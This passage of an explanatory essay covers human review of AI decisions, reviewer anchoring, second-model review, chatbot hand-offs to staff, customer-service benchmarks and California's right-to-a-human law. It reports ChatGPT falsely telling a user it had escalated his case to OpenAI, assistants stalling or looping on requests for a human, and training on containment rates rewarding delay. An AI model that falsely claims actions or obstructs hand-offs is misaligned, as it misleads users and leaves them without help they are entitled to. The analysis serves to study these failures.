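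For decisions that carry a right to human review, the deployer can instead use the second system to rank appeals, so that reviewers read the most urgent and promising ones first but eventually read them all. People with unusual cases may still wait longest. Reviewers could take every tenth case at random from the back of the queue, which would shorten some of those waits and show which cases the software ranks too low.

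### A fixed number of challenges

Some sports give players a few challenges and let them keep each one that succeeds. Players face a similar choice about when to object as people affected by AI decisions, although in these sports a machine reviews human decisions, whereas here a human reviews the AI's.

In professional tennis, officials call balls in or out, and players have two or three challenges per set. When a player challenges a call, Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, decides it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) reports that players very rarely run out of challenges. Major League Baseball introduced a similar rule in 2026 for umpires' calls of balls and strikes, and each team starts a game with two challenges. In a 2024 league survey, 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires and 23%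 preferred full automation (*Inside Baseball*, 2026).

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,447 challenges in 1,974 baseball games, about four a game, of which 53.6% succeeded. The limit on challenges thus seems compatible with fairly selective use. But players also left many wrong calls unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it only about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side about 31% to 65%.

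People can lose out by not requesting a review. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes how Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals did not challenge a called third strike with two runners on base, although public tracking data placed the pitch outside the strike zone. The call ended the inning, and his team still had both of its challenges.

Fear of running out of challenges doesn't seem to explain most of this silence. Lee and colleagues found that teams with one challenge left used it about as readily as teams with two, except when the call looked very likely to be wrong. Players' decisions followed what they could see at the time more closely than the exact position of the ball. Telling people the facts behind a decision may therefore do more to produce well-founded requests than changing the number of challenges allowed.

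A renewable allowance suits people who receive many decisions, such as online sellers and advertisers. Suppose a platform gives each seller two challenges, deducts one only when a challenge fails, and has reviewers who are right 90% of the time. A seller who disputes only wrong decisions will get 20 reviews on average before running out, while one who disputes only correct decisions will get about two. The platform doesn't have to judge motives or charge a fee, but it does need good reviewers. If they recognise only half of the wrong decisions, the seller with good cases will run out after four reviews on average.

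An allowance effectively gives someone who is refused one loan in five years the right to a single appeal. It would stop repeated requests but would not reduce the 44,000 appeals in the lender example, since each comes from a different person.

The limit would wrongly deter people who face many decisions and are saving their last challenge. A courier might accept a wrong deduction of eight euros because he may need the challenge if the platform suspends him. The platform can remove this reason by exempting appeals against suspensions from the limit. But he may still leave small mistakes unchallenged, and the platform would notice which ones.

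Tennis officials changed their calls in a similar way after Hawk-Eye review began. For balls landing within 20 millimetres of the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because these are more awkward to reverse, since they stop the rally and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. A platform that knows couriers won't use a challenge on an eight-euro deduction has less reason to get small deductions right, so it should audit those decisions at random.

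## When a human reviewer improves the decision

In the lender example, reviewers are right 90% of the time, whether or not the software was right. Real reviewers may do much worse, especially if they are in a hurry, lack evidence or have already seen the software's answer. By the *q* + *r* − 1 rule, their reviews may then add more errors than they remove. The benefit of a right to review therefore depends on how the reviewers work.

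### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, adopts four conditions for human oversight from earlier research. The person overseeing a system must have the power to override it, the freedom to use that power, the relevant information, and intentions that fit the role. The paper adds that they need enough time and, for specialised decisions, expertise. The paper is mainly about staff who supervise a system while it runs, but applied to appeals, its conditions mean that a reviewer needs authority, evidence, time, competence and independence.

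Some reviewers have authority on paper but not in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Reviewers can also lack competence. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a tool that estimates the risk of violence by a partner, and some followed its output without question.

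Reviewers need evidence beyond the system's own data. In the packer's case, a reviewer who looks only at the warehouse log can confirm that her scanner was idle but can't find out why. Reviewers also need enough time, because finding out why takes longer than reading the log.

A reviewer is independent only if they didn't make the first decision and have no reason to protect it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments, staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but their targets were based on how many they issued. According to the EDPS, many staff passed notices without a proper review. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they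 tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

How often reviewers agree with the software is a poor test of these conditions, because frequent agreement can come from rubber-stamping or from careful review of an accurate system. Auditors found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the system were right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would agree with it just as often. To distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping, an auditor has to look at what reviewers do when the system is wrong.

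Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are generally unable to do the checking that oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Lazcoz and de Hert argued in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (2022) that human intervention fails unless the deployer also assesses, before and during use, whether the intervention makes a difference. More recent experiments show that the problem can be large.

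### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Anchoring is the tendency to keep one's judgment close to the first figure or answer one sees, even if it is irrelevant. A reviewer who distrusts the software may still be anchored by its score.

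*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

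Suppose the lender's reviewers behaved like these radiologists when handling the original 9,500 appeals, of which 5,000 concern wrong refusals.

| Reviewers | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time in both kinds of case | 4,500 | 450 | 4,050 |
| Like the most experienced radiologists | 2,275 | 797 | 1,478 |
| Like the least experienced radiologists | 990 | 914 | 76 |

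With the least experienced group, the lender would spend 285,000 euros to remove 76 errors. The comparison is rough, because radiologists choose among several ratings while a loan reviewer has two options, and because the experiment built up the radiologists' trust in the AI before showing them wrong suggestions. But it shows that a reviewer's accuracy on routine cases can greatly overstate their accuracy on appeals. The least experienced radiologists would be right about 74% of the time if one suggestion in ten were wrong, but only 48% of the time on cases like the lender's appeals.

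The effect looks smaller when researchers count all cases, including those where the AI is right. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. These reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Overall, the AI still made the experts more accurate.

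Researchers can measure how far advice moves people with the "weight of advice":

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. If a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a courier shared an account, sees the software's figure of 90% and settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues explain that moving about halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. People usually move only about 30% of the way. In the pathology experiment, the AI's figure had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

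Relying on software is often sensible, but it does harm when the software is wrong, as it often is in the cases people appeal.

### Whether to hide the answer

One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who worked on cases based on real patients. One group could see a customised GPT-4's analysis from the start. The other group answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

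The doctors who began alone scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%, but the gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. They also scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is harder to explain by chance. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, so it generally helped doctors to be drawn towards its answers.

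Hiding the answer, then, has a drawback if the software is usually right. In the lender example, it is right in 90% of all refusals but in only 47% of those that people appeal, so a reviewer who relies on it will do badly on appeals. The case for hiding the answer is therefore stronger in appeals than in diagnosis. However, the doctors in these studies had no patient telling them that the AI was wrong, and an appellant's objection may itself weaken automation bias by giving the reviewer a reason to doubt the software.

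Fully blind review is difficult because people rarely appeal approvals, so the reviewer can guess the original result. The deployer can still hide the score and the reasons until the reviewer has read the file, considered the person's evidence and recorded a provisional decision. The reviewer should then see the software's reasons, which may include something the reviewer missed, such as one phone being used to log in to six accounts. If reviewers have to explain any change of mind, an auditor can check whether the software's answer corrected their mistakes or caused new ones.

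This procedure needn't take much longer. Doctors in the trial spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 when they could see the AI's analysis from the start. For the most serious decisions, a deployer could also have two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer, which the EDPS calls a parallel "four-eyes" check. That would double the staff cost, to 60 euros per appeal in the lender example.

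### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Asking reviewers for an independent opinion makes little sense if their opinions are much worse than the software's. In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. A patient who appealed this AI's diagnosis to one of these physicians would usually get a worse answer if the physician had the same information as the AI.

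Physicians who see an AI's answer may still do worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. But even less knowledgeable people can sometimes improve the result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a model were more accurate than either the model alone or students without it.

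An appeal also differs from Microsoft's test in ways that favour the human reviewer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers turned published cases into step-by-step encounters in which the doctor or AI system chose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. But in many appeals, the problem is that the software never asked the relevant question and could not have asked it.

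The published cases also had known diagnoses, whereas an appeal may depend on a judgment, such as whether a courier's excuse is good enough. Nor were the cases chosen because someone thought MAI-DxO had got them wrong. A system that is right 83% of the time may be right much less often in the cases that patients would contest. As EconoTimes points out, the comparison also didn't include specialist teams or patient outcomes. A deployer can hire specialists in the kind of dispute it handles.

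A reviewer who interprets the same data less accurately than the software can still improve the decision by considering facts the software didn't have. Without such facts, a review can add errors. Suppose 1,000 couriers appeal against suspensions for sharing accounts, and 100 of them are innocent. If staff reassess only the platform's data and are right 85% of the time, they reinstate 85 innocent couriers and 135 guilty ones. The platform then makes 50 more errors than if it had rejected every appeal.

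Now suppose staff may reverse a suspension only because of new evidence, such as a police report showing that someone stole the courier's phone. Half of the innocent couriers can provide such evidence, and staff accept it 90% of the time. Staff also believe false evidence from 1% of the guilty couriers. They therefore reinstate 45 innocent couriers and nine guilty ones, which reduces the number of errors by 36. Staff are no better at detecting shared accounts than before, but their task is now to judge whether the report is genuine and explains the suspicious logins.

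Sometimes the reviewer can correct the data and run the software again. This works for a wrong income figure, but not for a stolen phone if the software has no field for recording the theft. The rule also doesn't help the 50 innocent couriers who have no new evidence because the software produced the wrong result from correct facts. A second AI system might help them more than a person would.

### A second AI system as the reviewer

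An AI system can review a case in seconds, at very low cost, and apply the same standard at any time of the day or week. It can also review decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose the lender runs a second model on all 100,000 refusals for ten cents each and sends the ones it flags as wrong to its staff, who are right 90% of the time. The model flags 5% of the correct refusals. It flags 60% of the wrong ones if it tends to make different mistakes from the first model, but only 20% if it tends to make similar ones.

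| | Appeals only | Second model, different blind spots | Second model, similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that staff review | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Right refusals that staff review | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Net reduction in errors | 4,050 | 4,950 | 1,350 |
| Total cost | 285,000 euros | 325,000 euros | 205,000 euros |

A good second model would correct more errors than appeals do, and would help people who would never have appealed. But a model too similar to the first would correct only a third as many errors as appeals do. Two models are likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data, and neither can use a fact missing from the file.

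Microsoft's MAI-DxO system shows that one model can catch some of its own mistakes. The Chinese technology site DoNews explains in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) that a single model plays the roles of five doctors, one of whom looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 working alone concentrated on nerve problems and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. But adding more roles would hardly have helped if the model's training had not covered scurvy.

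AI reviewers can be anchored by an earlier answer too. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging from the transcripts, it didn't always do so. A deployer can solve this by not showing the second model the first decision. Blind review is harder to arrange with staff, who can infer the first decision if they know that people appeal only when they lose.

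A more basic objection is that no individual has to answer for the result. If two AI systems refuse someone, no person has examined the case or can explain why the refusal was right. The deployer remains responsible, but it can cite the second system as proof that it took care. Adding a human reviewer at the end doesn't fully solve this. The EDPS warns that organisations may blame the person at the controls for failures in the wider system, so the reviewer needs real authority and enough time to do more than take the blame.

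A reasonable arrangement would let the second AI system reverse a decision on its own but not issue a final rejection. Many people would get a quick correction, and anyone still dissatisfied could ask for a human review. Where the law requires human intervention, the AI stage can come before it but can't replace it. However, some people will give up each time they have to make another request, as some users of online platforms do. So for serious decisions, such as dismissing an employee or refusing hospital care, the deployer should pass unresolved appeals to a human automatically.

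### What the deployer gains from a review

Deployers decide how much time and authority reviewers get, so the quality of review depends on what deployers gain from it. A review that almost never changes anything takes little staff time, because each review can be quick and people stop asking for one once they hear it is pointless. A generous review attracts more requests, including unfounded ones.

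Some deployers still have good reason to offer proper reviews. Suppose the lender earns 1,000 euros from a borrower who repays and loses 3,000 on one who doesn't. Correcting 4,500 wrong refusals earns it 4.5 million euros, while the 450 bad loans and the reviews cost about 1.6 million, so it gains about 2.9 million. A health insurer that reverses a wrong refusal usually has to pay for the treatment. A platform with plenty of couriers may gain little by reinstating one.

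Olckers and Walsh (2026), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, model the related choice of whether to offer recourse, not whether to correct errors. For example, Apple invites some, but not all, of the people it has refused a credit card to reduce their debts or make payments on time for several months, after which they can get the card.

In the model, a lender sees only a score, from which it estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is profitable. A profitable applicant brings in *a*, an unprofitable one costs *b*, and completing the steps makes either worth *g* more. Shares *s* of the profitable applicants and *t* of the unprofitable ones complete the steps. The lender's expected gain is

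- *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* if it accepts the applicant
- *ps*(*a* + *g*) + (1 − *p*)*t*(*g* − *b*) if it offers recourse
- zero if it rejects the applicant.

Let *a* be 1,000 euros, *b* 3,000 and *g* 100, with *s* at 80% and *t* at 50%. Without recourse, the lender accepts everyone with at least a 75% chance of being profitable. With recourse, it rejects people below about 62%, offers recourse between 62% and 93%, and accepts only those above 93%. Applicants between 62% and 75% gain a chance of a loan. But those between 75% and 93% are worse off, because they must now work for a loan they would have got immediately.

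Olckers and Walsh don't model appeals, but their reasoning suggests a risk. An appeal doesn't make anyone a better borrower, so *g* is zero, and *s* and *t* become the shares who appeal and win. If reviews cost the lender nothing, it gains by refusing everyone below 88% and letting those above 65% appeal. Some people it would otherwise have approved would have to appeal to get their loan, and some good borrowers among them never would. More accurate reviewers would strengthen this incentive. If only 10% of unprofitable applicants appealed and won, the lender would offer appeals to people with a chance as low as 27%, but would immediately approve only those above 93%. A regulator should therefore check whether a deployer that introduces generous appeals also starts refusing more people.

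Deployers can improve their reviewers' incentives by testing them on cases with known answers. Some X-ray screening systems insert fictional threats among the real images and tell the screener at once whether they spotted them. A lender could similarly mix plainly wrong refusals in with the real appeals, then judge its reviewers by how many of those refusals they correct instead of how many appeals they close. The lender has a financial reason to do this because it wants the good borrowers back, but an insurer that saves money on each wrongly refused treatment will probably do it only if a regulator insists.

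## What AI assistants do when a user asks for a human

Someone who wants a human to review their case often has to ask a company's chatbot or AI phone agent first. The assistant may connect them to staff, try to solve the problem itself or just keep talking. Customers who never reach a reviewer can't benefit from human review, however good it is.

### From the request to the hand-off

A language model can transfer a conversation to a staff member only if the deployer has given it a tool for doing so. The tool is a function the model can call to make the company's software put the conversation in a staff member's queue. If the model writes that it has transferred the conversation but hasn't called the tool, no transfer takes place. The deployer also writes instructions, which customers normally don't see, about when to call the tool. When a customer types "I want a person", the model reads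 the message together with those instructions and either calls the tool or writes a reply.

Companies seldom publish the instructions they give AI assistants for handling requests for a human, but researchers publish the ones they write for tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank called Rho-Bank. If the bank's assistant can't solve a problem, it must ask whether the customer wants a human and transfer them only if they agree. If it can solve the problem but the customer still wants a human, it must say that it can help and try to do so. After the customer has asked four times, the assistant "may" transfer them, so it can also refuse again. The bank's internal documents can override these rules in particular situations.

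In other systems, the model doesn't make the final decision. The customer-service system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes uses a program to track requests for a human throughout the conversation. The AI can propose a hand-off, but fixed rules determine whether it happens. This makes the outcome more predictable and prevents a single angry word from triggering a transfer. But the program resets its counts when the subject changes, so a customer who asks for a person about a late parcel, and then about a refund, may have to start again.

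*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the human should receive in a hand-off:

- the original goal, word for word
- a summary of what the assistant has done and what failed
- the reason for the hand-off
- a saved copy of the assistant's state, so that it can resume the work later
- a suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion.

With all this, staff don't have to make the customer start again. But the summary and the suggestion come from the system the customer wanted to get away from, and they could anchor staff as the AI's ratings anchored the radiologists. The guide's example reasons for a hand-off are that the assistant is stuck, unsure or beyond its abilities, and they don't include a request from the customer.

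### How customer-service tests score a transfer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Sierra, was the first in a widely used family of customer-service tests. One language model plays a customer and another plays the assistant of a shop or an airline. The assistant can look up and change records in a database, and it can transfer the customer to a human. Its policy is to transfer customers if, and only if, it can't handle the request with the actions available to it, so a customer's wish for a human is not by itself a reason to transfer them.

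The score for a task is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output),

where *r*(action) is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and 0 otherwise, and *r*(output) is 1 if the assistant's replies contain all the information the customer needed.

If a customer wants to return a water bottle and the assistant transfers her without recording the return, it has transferred too soon and scores zero because the database lacks the return. In another case, a passenger has flown the first leg of a trip and wants to cancel the rest. Under the airline's policy, the assistant can't help and must transfer him. If it cancels the trip anyway, it scores zero. But if it argues with him at length before transferring him, or never transfers him, the database is still as it should be. The assistant then gets full marks under the formula, unless the task also requires particular information in the replies. The original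 test therefore penalises many premature transfers but can miss late ones. Yao and colleagues accept that an assistant can break the policy and still get full marks.

They also measure reliability with pass^*k*, the probability that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in three of four attempts, pass^1 is 75%. Pass^2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, and pass^4 is zero.

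In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the tasks in these older tests, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The Rho-Bank test is harder because the assistant has to find the relevant rules and tools in 698 documents. In March 2026 the best model on this test, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. In Sierra's later results GPT-5.5 led with 37.4%, and it completed 20.6% of the tasks in all four of four attempts (pass^4).

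Assistants that talk on the phone have improved too. ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026) reports that voice agents completed 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, though background noise still causes them trouble.

These scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how often a model transferred someone at the wrong time. But they help in judging a rule that the assistant must try to help before transferring the customer. A shop's assistant that completes more than 80% of its tasks will usually give the customer what she needs, even if she would have preferred a person. On tasks as hard as Rho-Bank's, an assistant that assures customers it can help will be wrong more often than not.

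Sierra found in transcripts that when simulated customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents again for the right escalation procedure, while weaker models kept to their original plan. GPT-5.5 was therefore more likely to find any exception the bank had written that allowed an earlier transfer to a human.

The tests have weaknesses. Barres, a co-author of several of them, says the March 2026 release corrected faulty tasks. In October, *J-tau* (2026) still found tasks that nobody could solve or that had no single right answer, and a way of combining scores that overrates some models. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites work showing that small ambiguities in a policy can decide whether a conversation counts as a success. Transfer rules can easily be ambiguous. For example, the airline's assistant must refuse requests that break the policy and transfer requests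 it lacks the power to handle, but a passenger's request may seem to fit both rules.

Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. Shi and colleagues say that their simulation leaves out much of the variety in how people write and what they know, although annotators found serious errors by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 Rho-Bank conversations. A variant called τ-Trait gives the customers traits such as impatience to test whether assistants remain reliable.

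### Testing the decision to hand over

*SCOPE* (2026) includes a more direct check, based on whether the conversation warranted a human and whether the assistant's last reply connected the customer to one. The assistant passes if both answers are yes or both are no, so it fails if it transfers someone needlessly or doesn't transfer someone who needs it. Giving the customer a phone number, email address or link to a help page doesn't count as a connection. Because the second question covers only the last reply, an assistant can pass even if it delayed the transfer for a long time.

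*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies how models decide for themselves when to involve a human. It tests them on five kinds of decision, including loan approval and content moderation. If *p* is the probability that the model's decision is right, *w* the cost of a wrong decision and *l* the cost of human labour, then acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average. If the human always gets it right, the model should escalate when

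(1 − *p*)*w* > *l*.

If a human review costs 30 euros and a mistake costs 400, an assistant should escalate whenever the chance of a mistake is above 7.5%. In the experiments in *Act or Escalate?*, some models tended to escalate and others to act alone. Replacing one model with another may therefore change how many customers reach a human, even if the deployer's instructions stay the same. The paper tests several remedies and concludes that reliable behaviour requires training models to reason explicitly about their uncertainty and the costs of reviews and mistakes.

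The formula doesn't include the customer's request, and its result depends on whose costs it counts. If a wrongly refused refund costs the customer 400 euros but the company only 20, a model that counts only the company's costs will never hand the case to a human when doing so costs 30 euros.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports on an assistant that questions upset customers and directs them to the right team. More than 90% of its hand-offs were warranted (precision), and it made more than 90% of the warranted hand-offs (recall). If both figures were exactly 90% and 100 customers needed a human, the assistant would transfer 90 of them, along with ten people who didn't need one, and leave ten people in distress with the software. Automated ratings of qualities such as frustration and empathy matched human ratings only about 60% of the time.

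### What happens when staff take over

The most detailed evidence from real customers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works at Alibaba. In one group, an AI system handled simple, standard problems while workers supervised it and took over when necessary. Workers in the other group handled every chat themselves.

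The AI shortened the chats it was eligible to handle and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem. But customers rated these chats much lower. Only 17% of all chats in the study got a rating, so the drop in satisfaction may be larger or smaller among customers who didn't rate their chats. The system dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Service quality held up when an algorithm called in a worker to take over from the AI because the problem was beyond its abilities. Quality held up less well when the algorithm was reacting to signs of customer frustration, partly because workers then made less effort. They sent fewer messages and did less to find information and offer solutions. Workers did better when they stepped in on their own judgment, before the customer became upset.

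Pay may be part of the explanation. Workers earned a quality bonus on chats that only humans handled, but their pay for the AI's chats depended on volume, so a worker who took over from the AI apparently earned nothing extra for doing it well. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same for technical problems, where workers made more effort.

In this experiment, an algorithm or a supervisor started each hand-off, so the results don't directly show what happens when customers ask for one. But they suggest a drawback of rules like Rho-Bank's. Workers helped least when the customer was already frustrated by the time they took over, as a customer who has had to ask four times is likely to be.

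### Hand-offs that never took place

An assistant can also say that it has involved a human when it hasn't. In 2025, Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur from Ontario, had a long series of conversations with ChatGPT that left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read all of them and reported that October that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

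Brooks tried to report the problem so that OpenAI could fix it for other users. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", according to Futurism. When Brooks asked for proof, it said the conversation had automatically triggered a critical internal process, but ChatGPT could not escalate anything. Adler called this one of the most painful parts of the conversations to read, and recommends that companies stop misleading users about what their AI can do.

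Brooks has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Tech Justice Law Project says his case is part of a coordinated proceeding in California, and argues that OpenAI designed the model he used, GPT-4o, to flatter users and keep them talking. The false reports of an escalation are a narrower problem, and may harm users even if the model doesn't flatter them. A person who believes that staff are already looking at the case has less reason to contact the company another way.

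A model can say it has passed a customer's request to a human even if it has no tool for doing so. Rho-Bank's instructions forbid the assistant to make up actions it can take for the customer, but the tests described above could easily miss a breach. In τ-bench, a false claim to have alerted a manager doesn't change the database. *SCOPE* judges hand-offs by the text of the reply and counts telling the customer that a human will contact them as a connection. A convincing false claim would therefore pass. A deployer can check such claims against the record of tools the model called.

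Sometimes the customer can see that the hand-off has failed. In July 2026 hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, taking $125. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) reports that PayPal's AI assistant said it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer word for word. At Rho-Bank she would have qualified for a transfer at her first "Yes", because the assistant couldn't solve her problem and she had accepted its offer.

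### What a company gains when customers give up

*Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that AI assistants handle many routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour. It also describes "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) claims that "everybody hates them" and that companies use them to save on staff costs.

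Many companies judge an assistant by the share of conversations that end without a human, often called the containment rate. This measure includes customers who gave up as well as those whose problems the assistant solved. Suppose 1,000 people contact a company. The assistant solves the problems of 600 people but can't help the other 400, who ask for a human. The company could transfer them at the first request or, as at Rho-Bank, at the fourth. Suppose a fifth of those still asking give up after each refusal.

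| | Transfer at the first request | Transfer at the fourth request |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the assistant solves | 600 | 600 |
| Customers who reach a human | 400 | 205 |
| Customers who give up | 0 | 195 |
| Containment rate | 60% | 79.5% |

The second policy looks much better by this measure, although it solves no more problems at the first stage and leaves 195 people without help. The rate would still be 79.5% if the assistant had solved all 195 problems.

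If the company trains a model to raise this rate, the model gets the same reward for making a customer give up as for helping them. Training would favour replies that delay a hand-off, such as one more clarifying question, even if nobody at the company wanted that. This is a prediction from the incentive. A loop like Pollick's doesn't confirm it, because a broken connection between the assistant and the staff queue could produce the same loop.

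Counting repeat contacts makes the measure harder to game. Alibaba records whether a customer comes back about the same problem within seven days, which happened after 43% of the chats in the experiment. A company could count a conversation as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back, but this would miss people who give up. To find them, the company would have to ask a random sample of customers whose conversations ended without a hand-off whether their problem was solved.

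### Laws on reaching a human

Most rights to human review apply only to important decisions, such as refusing a loan. As Elliott points out, they don't help someone like Pollick, whose account was hacked. California's AB 1609, which Governor Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service in general. The right to a human agent starts on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

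The bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. During business hours, they must give Californian customers a simple way to ask for a human, such as by telling the chatbot. The business must then make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

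The bill at first required a human within five minutes, a stricter rule that the Reason Foundation called too rigid in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). A communications workers' union sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026). The union's members may benefit if companies need more staff, but that doesn't make the complaints about chatbots less true.

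The law doesn't forbid an assistant from trying to help first, but the 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a human. A company that makes people ask four times would take a risk if it started counting at the fourth request. It would have a better defence if the whole exchange took five minutes and a human then answered.

A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would be enough, or only one able to resolve the issue. The final text defines a customer service agent as a person who provides direct service or support, with no mention of authority to fix the problem. A business could therefore comply by connecting Pollick to someone who can't restore her money. In that respect, the law gives customers less than a right to human review, which normally requires a reviewer who can change the decision.

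The law has other gaps:

- It doesn't cover services with a free version that users can pay to upgrade, which probably excludes many chatbots and social networks.
- It exempts credit reporting agencies and most communications by hospitals, including those about billing and prior authorisation.
- The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.
- It bans presenting a chatbot as a human, but has no specific rule against a chatbot that falsely says it has alerted one.

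Customers can't sue under the law, but public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't specify whether each ignored customer is a separate violation. If so, ignoring 1,000 customers could cost a company nearly $10 million, but if the whole practice is one violation, it would cost at most $5,000. Businesses can defend themselves by showing that they used commercially reasonable standards designed to comply.

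California already had a narrower law for food delivery. Since January 2026, AB 578 has required delivery platforms to provide access to human representatives when automation can't resolve a problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. Under AB 1609, customers only have to ask for a human, without showing that the software has failed.

There is no equivalent federal law. In August 2024 the White House announced plans for a rule that would let callers reach a person by pressing one button. The consumer finance regulator was supposed to draft the rule, but Elliott reports that the agency never published a proposal. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in both houses of Congress, would require businesses to disclose where their customer-service agents are located, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

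EU law requires traders to give consumers traditional means of contact, such as a postal address and telephone number, so a chatbot can't be the only channel. But Inside Privacy notes that the European Commission's review found no general right to demand a human when dealing with a company's chatbot. The Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the third quarter of 2026 but had not said whether the proposal would create such a right.

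## How an AI model should treat a request to escalate

A user who asks an AI model for a human may want one of three things. Some users want to talk to the deployer's staff. Others want the company that made the model to check a refusal or safety flag they think was a mistake. Others may want to contest a decision that the model announced but didn't make, such as a lender's rejection of their loan application.

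| What the user wants | Who can change the result | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
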